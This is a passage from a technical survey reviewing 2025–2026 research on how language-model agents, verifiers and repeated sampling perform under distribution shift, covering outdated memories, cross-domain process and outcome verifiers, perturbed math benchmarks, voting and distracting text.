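A memory can mislead an agent even when it records a success at a very similar task. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to find, clean, heat and move objects. For each of 134 tasks, the researchers retrieved ten relevant successes from a collection that used an older command format.

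With these memories, Qwen2.5-14B's success rate fell from 72.4% to 20.1%. The more capable models fell less, Qwen2.5-72B from 87.3% to 69.4% and GPT-5.4-mini from 78.4% to 59.7%.

The memories' outdated command format hurt the 14B model more than their length, which averaged over 15,000 tokens. Cutting them to about 2,000 tokens raised the model's success rate only to 23.1%, whereas changing 19 of 877 lines to the current format raised it to 82.1%, almost 10 points above the result without memory. Newly collected memories in the current format gave 79.9%.

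The interface had changed, while the household tasks had stayed almost the same. A system that retrieves memories by similarity of meaning could not detect the change, because the old attempts were still relevant. Their success labels were also accurate, since the commands had worked when the agent used them. Li and colleagues could repair the memories because they had an exact list of old and new commands. They note that their method cannot correct a command missing from the list.

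### When stored experience is an asset under shift

Stored experience is most likely to help after a shift if the new environment stays stable, later tasks depend on the same details, and reliable feedback shows which attempts worked. It may not help if the tasks share only a subject or a set of tools.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a simulated customer. The agents could already search about 700 policy documents. They went through the set four times, and after each conversation they could write a rule for later use. Some agents were told only whether they had succeeded, while others also received the correct actions after a failure. The table shows how many tasks were solved. Without memory, the agents did not improve over the four passes.

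| Model and feedback | First pass | Fourth pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6 | No lasting rise |
| – success or failure | 5 | 14 |
| – correct actions after a failure | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 22 | No lasting rise |
| – correct actions after a failure | 26 | 48 |

The improvement came when the model repeated the same tasks. During the first pass, the model could already draw on rules from most of the earlier tasks when it reached the later ones, yet its success rate was about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each banking task depends on its own decisive rule, which leaves little to transfer. Their experiment therefore supports using memory for recurring requests, but not for new ones. They work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition once.

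The rules transferred between models. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it used the rules from Claude Sonnet 5's run, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's rules. The 97 tasks were the same, so the test shows that another model can use the rules, but not that the rules apply to other questions.

Whether retrieval helps also depends on the type of task. In *TIMA* (Sui, Fu and colleagues, 2026), plain retrieval of past text lowered the accuracy of two small models by 1 to 4 points on mathematics and programming, but raised it by 3 to 14 points on questions that require facts from several documents. Retrieved text can supply a missing fact, but the solution to one mathematics problem may only distract the model from the next.

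Sui and colleagues' own method keeps the main model frozen but trains a smaller network beside it during use. The smaller network turns recent steps into eight vectors, which the main model receives along with the text. This network learns from the agent's actions, without correct answers. These updates raised average accuracy by about 4 points over the same system without them. Both versions started with 300 successful attempts from each benchmark's training data or a related collection, so neither had to adapt to a wholly unfamiliar task.

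Learning from its own output also made the small network forget. Accuracy on one block of document questions fell from 44.7% to 36.9% after four further rounds of updates on other questions. When the system ignored steps on which the model was uncertain, accuracy fell only from 45.6% to 43.7%.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an online comparison by Fallah and colleagues (2026) in which updating the weights beat in-context learning on a task that involved following instructions under adversarial conditions. The two results may be compatible, because context quickly gives a model information about how an environment works, while repeated rewards may be better at changing the model's habits, as GRPO did with the skipped checks.

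The number of tasks could also affect the ranking. The database environment had twice as many tasks as the others, and when the agent saved the best attempt from each round, its context could hold attempts from only 15 to 19 of the 43 earlier tasks. It was also the only environment where GRPO alone beat every context policy with frozen weights, though by less than half a point. Mirtaheri and colleagues expect that longer streams of tasks, or better ways of selecting and compressing memories, could change the ranking.

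## Verifiers used outside the domain they were trained on

Best-of-N leaves the answering model's weights unchanged, but it relies on a trained verifier to pick the answer. That verifier may face new kinds of question, such as legal questions after training on mathematics, or solutions written by a different model. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls these shifts "question OOD" and "step OOD" (OOD means out of distribution).

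### Solutions written by another model

A process verifier trained on GPT-4's solutions worked poorly for PaLM 2, so Snell and colleagues trained a new one on PaLM 2's own solutions. To label each step, they had PaLM 2 continue from it repeatedly and estimated how often it reached the right answer. Search could still exploit the verifier's scores, even though the verifier now matched the answering model. On easy questions, beam search, which extends only the highest-scoring partial solutions, became less accurate as its budget grew, and some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive, uninformative steps.

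Labels made this way also depend on how capable the model that continues the solution is. If a weak model usually fails from a step, that step gets a low score even if a stronger model could finish from there. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) suggests that this is why process verifiers trained on a Mistral model's solutions brought smaller gains when a different model generated the answers. Outcome verifiers lost accuracy in the same test.

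A coding study suggests that training on one model's faulty work can help a verifier catch errors from other sources. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write tests that reject faulty software repairs. During reinforcement learning, the tests had to catch altered versions of the model's own repairs and its other failed attempts. After this training, the tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong repairs in a fixed set from several generators, up from 73.0%. They also accepted more of the correct ones, so the model had not simply become stricter. Precision, the share of accepted repairs that were correct, also rose on three other coding benchmarks.

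A verifier can find another model's solutions easier to judge than its own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) prompted general models to check solutions without training them as verifiers. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, they measured how much higher the share of correct solutions was among those the verifier accepted than among all solutions. This difference was largest when the verifier and the answering model came from different families, and smallest when a model checked its own work. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. A new answering model can therefore help a prompted verifier, because the two share fewer mistakes. But a trained verifier may also face errors that were missing from its training data.

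### Four types of verifier

A discriminative verifier is a classifier that outputs a score directly. A generative verifier writes out a check of the solution and then gives a verdict. Either can judge the solution as a whole (outcome) or step by step (process), which makes four types.

| Type | Training data | Score for a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative outcome | Solutions labelled right or wrong | One number between 0 and 1 |
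| Discriminative process | Steps labelled right or wrong, up to the first error | One number per step, combined into one |
| Generative outcome | Written checks whose verdict matches the solution's label | Probability of "Yes, correct" after a written check |
| Generative process | Written checks whose verdict on every step matches the step labels | Probability of "Yes, correct" after a check that stops at the first error |

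For the generative types, the score is the average over M written checks of

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2 at the end of one check, that check contributes 0.75.

A discriminative process verifier needs a rule for combining its step scores. If four steps score 0.9, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9, the lowest score is 0.4, the product is about 0.31, the average is 0.79 and the last score is 0.9. Snell and colleagues used the last score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the lowest in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They found that with 16 solutions per question, the choice of rule changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

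### From mathematics to 14 subjects

Mathematics verifiers tend to lose their benefit in distant subjects, but they do little harm if they only weight votes. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two discriminative process verifiers on MMLU-Pro, which has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution's vote counted in proportion to its score. The table gives the accuracy of an unweighted majority vote and the points each verifier added.

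| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |

Weighted voting limits the damage from a poor verifier because the number of votes for each answer still matters. In best-of-N, where the verifier's scores alone determine the answer, the mathematics verifiers failed to beat majority voting outside mathematics.

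Zeng and colleagues then trained a verifier on all 14 subjects, and it outperformed the mathematics verifiers both in mathematics and in other subjects. To check that it had not just learned the format of MMLU-Pro, they trained two more verifiers on equal amounts of the new data. The one trained on a random mix of subjects outperformed the one trained only on mathematics questions, including by a small margin in mathematics.

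Lee and colleagues compared all four types of verifier. For mathematics, they trained the verifiers on PRM800K, the public set of human step labels that had worked poorly for PaLM 2, and used them to choose among 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Among the discriminative verifiers, process scoring beat outcome scoring, and the smaller outcome verifier did worse than a majority vote. Both generative types beat the discriminative ones, with the generative outcome verifier slightly ahead of the generative process verifier. The usual belief that process scoring is better in mathematics therefore held only for discriminative verifiers.

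For the wider test, they trained the verifiers on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions and tested them on 2,063 other questions from the same subjects. Four of the five models that answered the test questions had contributed no solutions to the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent with 16 solutions per question. The last column shows how often at least one of the 16 was correct.

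| Answering model | One answer | Majority vote | Discr. outcome | Discr. process | Gen. outcome | Gen. process | Any correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| gemma-2-9b | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
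| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The generative outcome verifier performed best for every answering model, gaining 10 to 25 points over a single answer. The discriminative verifiers transferred less evenly, beating majority voting by about 7 points on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions but by less than 1 point on Llama-3.1-70B's, where the generative outcome verifier still led by 4. This drop is not necessarily due to unfamiliar writing, since the larger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

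Lee and colleagues describe the generative process verifier as "not competitive", and it did trail the generative outcome verifier by 2 to 6 points. But with 16 solutions to choose from, it was never more than 1.5 points behind either discriminative verifier, and it beat both when the solutions came from gemma-2-9b or Llama-3.1-70B. With only two solutions, it was the weakest of the four verifier types for every answering model.

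The paper then tests the same verifiers, without further training, on GPQA Diamond, MedQA (medical exams) and LEXam (law exams), none of which were used to train them. It reports these results only as charts.

- On GPQA Diamond, the generative outcome verifier beat the other three types.
- On MedQA and LEXam, both generative types clearly beat both discriminative types. The outcome version beat the process version on SmolLM3-3B's solutions and roughly tied with it on gemma-2-9b's.

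The medical and legal tests used only these two answering models, because the others did very badly on them. The datasets were new to the verifiers, but the verifiers' training questions had covered health, law, physics, chemistry and biology, so the datasets test transfer to new exams more than to new subjects.

Generative verifiers also needed less training data. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each subject, the accuracy of discriminative verifiers fell sharply, while that of generative ones fell only modestly and sometimes rose. The generative verifiers had extra help, though, because they learned from checks written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, while the discriminative ones received only labels. The generative outcome verifier also took about 100 times as long per solution (0.057 seconds, against 0.0005 for the discriminative ones), and the comparison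 at equal numbers of solutions doesn't account for this.

### Errors that accumulate over steps

Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of process verifiers partly to solution length. Suppose a process verifier wrongly rejects each correct step 2% of the time, independently, and rejects a solution if it rejects any step. It then accepts a fully correct solution of T steps with probability 0.98^T, which is 90% for five steps but only 55% for 30. An outcome verifier gives one verdict on the whole solution, so its errors don't compound over steps in this way.

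Their theorem makes a similar argument about scores. Let the true probability that a solution is correct be the product of its step probabilities, and let the verifier multiply its estimates of them. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, so the errors add up. If Δ is the total error, σ² the average variance of a step's error, and errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, then

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T,

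where ρ limits how strongly nearby errors can cancel. With independent errors and σ = 0.1, the typical error is at least 0.2 for four steps and 1.0 for 100 steps. The score is then off by a factor of about 1.2 in the short solution and 2.7 in the long one. For a generative process verifier, the randomness of its written checks adds another term to σ².

The theorem gives outcome verifiers a limit that does not depend on length, but only because it assumes such a limit on the variance of their error. It also concerns the product of step scores, whereas the discriminative process verifiers in the main experiments used the lowest step score. Best-of-N depends on how the scores rank solutions to the same question, so an error that affects all of those scores equally does not change which solution is selected.

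The measurements support the theory better for generative process verifiers than for discriminative ones. On MMLU-Pro, both kinds were much worse than outcome verifiers at judging long solutions. But across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average solution length and improvement over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative process verifier and only −0.06 for the discriminative one. For the outcome verifiers, it was 0.40 and 0.32.

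Long solutions also give a model more chances to make a mistake and then correct it. Process verifiers usually treat everything after the first error as wrong, so they tend to reject solutions that recover. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer. Process verifiers did particularly badly on these, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. These solutions may include lucky guesses as well as recoveries. Accepting a lucky guess raises measured accuracy, but someone who needs sound reasoning might prefer that the verifier reject it.

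Lee and colleagues also checked whether outcome verifiers were only recognising correct final answers. When the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, these verifiers became much less accurate, so they must have been using the reasoning too.

### Noisy step labels

The other explanation is the quality of the labels. Experts in law or medicine are expensive, so Zeng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the correct answer and had it find the first bad step in each solution. They checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the labels for solutions marked fully correct and 70% for those marked as containing an error. From this they estimated that about 75% of all solutions had correct labels. When the prompt left out the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on the solutions marked correct fell from 83% to 7%.

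To test the effect of such errors, Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human step labels in the mathematics data. The discriminative process verifier got worse quickly, while the generative one held up. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) gives further evidence that label quality matters within mathematics. On MATH500, a process verifier trained on automatic pseudo-labels did substantially worse at best-of-N than the paper's own method of learning step scores.

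Still, label noise can't easily explain the whole difference between mathematics and other subjects. Zeng and colleagues estimate that PRM800K's human labels are around 80% accurate, not far above the 75% for their own labels.

The generative process verifier tolerated noise in mathematics, so Lee and colleagues looked for another cause of its trouble in other subjects and found one in how they had selected its training data. They kept a written check only if its verdict on every step matched the labels. If each verdict matches with probability 0.9, a check of five correct steps passes 59% of the time and one of 20 steps only 12%. This filter kept 28% of the checks (13.5% in engineering), compared with 51% for the outcome verifier, whose checks had to match only one label. The generative process verifier therefore trained mostly on short solutions and then had to judge long ones, a distribution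 shift created by the training procedure. Its results tended to be worse in subjects where the filter had changed the lengths more (a correlation of −0.63).

Two attempts to repair the data each raised accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions only from 64.3% to 64.8%, compared with 70.0% for the generative outcome verifier in the same test. One used a looser filter, which kept 45.5% of the checks and reduced the difference in lengths by about a third. The other relabelled the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Length and label noise may both contribute to the accuracy gap, but neither repair closed more than a tenth of it.

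### ThinkPRM's results outside mathematics

A generative process verifier, ThinkPRM, did much better in an earlier study, *Process Reward Models That Think*. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning reasoning models on 1,000 written checks of mathematics solutions. They kept only checks that matched human labels on every step, and this filtering used about 8,000 step labels. They mainly compared ThinkPRM with a discriminative process verifier that had the same base model but was trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K.

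ThinkPRM beat this rival by 8% (about seven questions) on 86 physics questions from GPQA Diamond and by 4.5% (about nine problems) on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Part of the physics lead came from a sharp fall in the rival's accuracy at 32 solutions, possibly a case of over-selection.

The two studies compared different things.

| | Khalifa and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
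| Training subjects in the wider test | Mathematics only | 14 subjects |
| Step labels | Human | Written by Llama-3.1-70B |
| Checks used to train the generative process verifier | 1,000 | 94,156 |
| Discriminative rival's training | Mathematics only | The same 14 subjects |
| Generative outcome verifier outside mathematics | Not tested | Tested |

The two studies' results don't contradict each other. Khalifa and colleagues found that a generative process verifier transferred better than a discriminative one when neither had been trained on the new subject. Lee and colleagues found that the two were about equal on MMLU-Pro, where both had been trained on the subjects, and that the generative one did better on the medical and legal examinations. Neither result shows that process scoring helped a generative verifier outside mathematics, because Khalifa and colleagues did not compare ThinkPRM,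 their generative process verifier, with a generative outcome verifier there.

Findings conflict more on how to select the written checks. Khalifa and colleagues found that keeping only checks with correct verdicts on every step produced a clearly better verifier than requiring only a correct final verdict, even though the stricter filter left half as many checks. That test used mathematics problems and human labels. The labels in the wider study were noisier, so the strict filter may have discarded many good checks along with the bad ones.

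ThinkPRM tests transfer more cleanly because its verifier training contained no physics or programming. But its base model had already been trained on plenty of both, so training on mathematics may mainly have taught it to apply existing knowledge methodically when checking solutions. Neither study trained a generative outcome verifier on mathematics alone and tested it on another subject, so the consistency of that type of verifier across Lee and colleagues' 14 subjects doesn't show that it would transfer best to a subject missing from its training.

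### Prompted verifiers and selectors

Khalifa and colleagues had poor results from prompting capable models to check solutions, an obvious alternative if training ties a verifier to its source data. Changing a few words of the instructions could shift the F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, by 3 to 4 points. The models often got stuck in loops or tried to solve the problem again instead of checking the solution. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 checks greatly reduced these failures in most models.

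Those were early reasoning models, and newer work again uses verifiers without special training. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies the same prompted method to coding, robotics and medical tasks. It compares candidate attempts in pairs and submits the one with the best overall score. No part of the method is fitted to a domain, although the model's training may cover some domains better than others.

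*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to compare candidate solutions and pick one. The model consistently beat majority voting, including on candidates from a model whose solutions it had not trained on. Training on mathematics transferred to code better than the reverse.

The best form of checking may still depend on the task. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared outcome and process judgements by models checking their own work in mathematics, code, science and instruction following. Process judgements did especially badly on instruction following, where a response can describe a sensible plan for meeting a constraint, such as a word count, and then fail to meet it. A step-by-step check may approve the plan and miss the failure in the finished text.

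## Altered problems, distracting text and hostile inputs

Researchers can create a distribution shift by changing only one thing in a known benchmark question. If accuracy falls, the edit is the likely cause, unless it also made the question harder or introduced a mistake. This design suits inference-time adaptation because the same method can run on both the original and edited questions, which makes its gains on each easy to compare.

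### Edits that keep the solution method and edits that break it

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from 279 problems at the highest difficulty level of the MATH dataset. Twelve annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version, usually made by changing numbers, can still be solved by the original method. The hard version changes as little of the text as possible but requires a different, more difficult method. Both versions change the correct answer, so a model cannot succeed by remembering the old one.

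In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. Seating twelve people instead of ten would be a simple edit, because the same counting method still works. In the hard edit, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the second presenter must also have the middle seat, which happens one time in three, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three had to sit together, but then followed the original solution and answered 1/12.

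The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

These models are long out of date, so the pattern matters more than the scores. All 18 did worse on the hard edits, but the annotators had deliberately made those problems harder, which alone would lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues manually checked 20 errors and estimate that 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from applying the old method or assumptions, while the rest were ordinary mistakes.

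The simple edits are better evidence about memorisation. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the numbers changed, as it solved 7.3% of the simple edits of training problems and 7.8% of the simple edits of test problems.

### A worked example whose method no longer applies

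Huang and colleagues also measured the gain from in-context learning. They put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, then asked for the answer to the edited version. A system that retrieves similar examples would probably choose the original too, since a search by meaning nearly always ranked it first, even for hard edits. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

| Model | Gain on simple edits | Gain on hard edits |
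|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +24.7 | +10.8 |
| GPT-4o | +15.1 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +10.8 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +5.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.0 | +0.7 |
| o1-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gain was much smaller when the example's method no longer worked. On these hard edits, the example still raised accuracy for 12 of the 18 models and lowered it for three.

These averages combine gains and losses on individual problems. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding the example corrected 57 wrong answers and made 27 right ones wrong. Huang and colleagues attribute the new errors to a misleading effect of the example, but some are probably due to chance. Claude solved the round-table problem in half of 20 repeated attempts, so two attempts at it would often differ even with identical prompts.

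Comparison with a random example suggests that showing the original problem helped more than it hurt. On the hard edits, GPT-4o scored 39.4% without an example, 37.3% with a random one from the same subject and 43.0% with the original. The original beat the random example for 14 of the 15 models in this test.

### Repeated sampling on edited problems

To study repeated sampling, Huang and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and eight from o1-mini. If c of N solutions are correct, they estimate pass@k for that problem as

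1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct solutions out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. For majority voting, they repeatedly held a vote among k of the N solutions, drawn at random. The paper presents the results as curves and draws no conclusion from them in its text.

Its two examples of memorised mistakes are more informative about voting. In one, the original problem asked for all the integers that solve an equation, and the hard edit asked for only the smallest. In 20 attempts at the edited problem, o1-mini gave the smallest integer in 15 and listed several integers in the other five. At that rate, a vote over 11 attempts is right about 97% of the time. On the round-table problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in ten of 20 attempts and made the memorised mistake in about three. In both cases the memorised answer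 was in the minority, so voting should usually reject it, but two problems chosen as illustrations can't show how common this is.

Newer tests automate the simple edits. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract the formula behind a word problem and propose new numbers. A program then recalculates the answer and puts the new numbers into the text. In one problem, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the altered version, she sells 30 clips and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36.

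The table compares accuracy on the original GSM8K questions with accuracy on altered questions from GSM8K and from two sets of shorter, more regular problems.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, altered | MAWPS, altered | MultiArith, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3 | 87.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0 | 80.6 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| Gemma4 31B | 81.4 | 74.2 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

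Barker and colleagues report larger falls on GSM8K, of 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma4. They measure each fall from 100% because they altered only questions that GPT-OSS had solved, but the other two models had not necessarily solved them. Compared with their overall scores on the unaltered GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 fell by about 2 points and Gemma4 by about 7. These last two figures may be too low, since the 732 selected questions were probably easier than average.

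GPT-OSS's true fall may be smaller than 12 points. It probably solved some of the original questions by luck and would have missed them on a second try. Automatic checks also can't guarantee that every altered question still makes sense, and only 39% of the GSM8K questions passed them. All three models took less than half as long per altered question as per original, so the runs may have differed in more than the numbers. Changing the numbers probably does cause some errors in longer word problems, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The scores are for single answers, so they don't show whether voting would correct these errors.

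### Voting on valid but unusual solutions

An edit can also change the solution a model has to check while leaving the question unchanged. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) used linear equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The standard solution subtracts 2x, then 7, and reaches x = −6. The altered solution adds unnecessary work, such as doubling both sides first, and reaches the same answer. Some solutions of both kinds contain an error. For each solution, a model has to judge whether the final answer is right, whether every step is valid, and which step, if any, is the first wrong one.

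The table gives accuracy in percent on the altered solutions.

| Model and method | Final answer | All steps | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, one reply | 76.3 | 54.1 | 24.1 |
| – seven votes | 32.0 | 31.1 | 35.1 |
| – fine-tuned, one reply | 73.3 | 69.4 | 42.9 |
| – fine-tuned, seven votes | 63.9 | 47.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, one reply | 71.7 | 52.7 | 14.4 |
| – seven votes | 34.4 | 53.6 | 30.1 |
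| – fine-tuned, one reply | 76.5 | 77.9 | 44.9 |
| – fine-tuned, seven votes | 78.2 | 84.5 | 81.7 |

Mazdarani and Toxtli attribute the fall from 76.3% to 32.0% to voting, which reinforces a consistent mistake whenever the vote margin is negative. Voting alone can't account for a fall this large. If a model's single replies to yes-or-no questions average 76%, seven votes lower its accuracy most when it is always right on two thirds of the items and right 29% of the time on the rest. Even then, accuracy falls only to about 70%. For seven votes to score 32%, the replies that went into the vote must have been right less than half the time.

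The single replies used greedy decoding, while the seven votes used sampling at a temperature of 0.3. The models had to reply in a strict machine-readable format, and an unreadable reply counted as wrong. The paper does not report how often replies were unreadable under either setting.

The voted verdicts also contradict each other. On valid altered solutions, GPT-OSS's votes correctly reported "no wrong step" 95.8% of the time but called the steps valid only 18.6% of the time, though the two verdicts mean the same thing. For single replies, the two rates nearly matched, at 24.7% and 24.4%. Voting on each verdict separately allows some contradictions, but these affect at least 77% of the valid altered solutions, which looks more like a problem with format or scoring than with reasoning. Voting also lowered accuracy on the final answer for standard solutions, from 97.7% to 85.8%.

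Fine-tuning did not reliably make voting useful either. After fine-tuning, voting improved Qwen3-14B's scores on all three judgements and nearly doubled its accuracy at finding the first error, but it still lowered two of the three scores for GPT-OSS. Each figure comes from one training run.

The results for single replies are more trustworthy. Three models without fine-tuning accepted 92% to 98% of the valid standard solutions but only 15% to 24% of the valid altered ones. A prompted model used as a verifier would therefore discard many correct solutions because they take an unusual route. Fine-tuning on explanations rewritten by a larger model raised GPT-OSS's acceptance rate for valid altered solutions from 24% to 95%, but the training data contained the same six kinds of detour as the test.

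### Longer reasoning among distractions

The main alternative to sampling many short chains of thought is generating one long one. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, a pattern they call inverse scaling. In one set-up, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the other, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning length, sorted them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each position.

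The nine models were three from Anthropic's Claude family, three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) and three with open weights (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1).

| Task | More reasoning on request | The model's own longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant mathematics in the question | Claude models got worse; o3-mini and o3 stayed nearly perfect; o4-mini improved | Claude models, o4-mini and the open-weight models got worse |
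| Counting two objects, with irrelevant Python code | Claude models got worse; OpenAI models improved | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse; most others changed little |
| Predicting a student's grade from habits, without examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 got worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse; most others were flat or erratic |
| Logic-grid puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved; the others were erratic | All nine got worse |

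In one counting question, the user has a board game and a video game and asks how many games there are. The question also contains distractors, such as a 13% probability that the games are imported and a 61% probability that they came from certain friends. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 when it did not reason first. With a large reasoning budget, 2 came up more than once in its reasoning as a possible answer, but the reasoning kept returning to the percentages, and it finally answered 26 (twice 13). On questions of this type, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest.

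Models also made mistakes when a question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, but asked only how many rooms the text mentioned. They often recognised the puzzle and tried to solve it. When more distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise, accuracy tended to go up, most clearly for o3. In the round-table mistake, a model similarly applied a known solution to a question that no longer called for it.

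On the logic puzzles, the effect of longer reasoning depended on how researchers varied the length. The same Claude models improved when asked to reason for longer, but when length was not controlled, their longer answers were less accurate than their shorter ones. A mistake in the reasoning may lead a model to write more. The mistake would then cause both the extra length and the wrong answer, and a shorter limit would not help. The counting results for Claude are stronger evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because accuracy fell with length whether or not researchers controlled it.

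### Tasks on which longer reasoning did no harm

Gema and colleagues found no inverse scaling on four standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant facts added. Those facts were easy to ignore, and the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Distractors from unrelated fields, such as philosophical remarks about fruit, lowered accuracy on the counting task by at most about 2 points.

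They also tested nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which collected tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. One task redefines a familiar symbol, for example setting π to 462, and then asks a question that depends on the new value. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference on these tasks, so the harm from longer reasoning is specific to certain combinations of task and model. The nine models tested were all from 2025 or earlier, and current models may not have the same weaknesses.

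Examples in the prompt removed most of the harm that longer reasoning caused in grade prediction. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned longer. Including eight or sixteen students with known grades in the prompt corrected this for every model except o3-mini.

The correction depended on the examples coming from the right distribution. In another version, students who studied more had better grades overall but worse grades within each of several groups. On a ten-point grade scale, the typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 points with examples from the test student's own group, 0.5 to 0.65 with examples from all groups, and 1.2 to 1.5 with examples from a different group. These errors stayed flat between about 100 and 20,000 reasoning tokens, so reasoning for longer did not make up for examples from the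 wrong group.

### Distractors in realistic tasks

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting text to 11 existing datasets. The text was a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a hard distractor, meaning text that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. The table gives scores without a distractor and with a hard one. MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents.

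| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 → 83.2 | 84.4 → 69.8 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.0 → 90.0 | 78.2 → 73.2 | 85.0 → 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 → 41.4 | 81.6 → 76.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |

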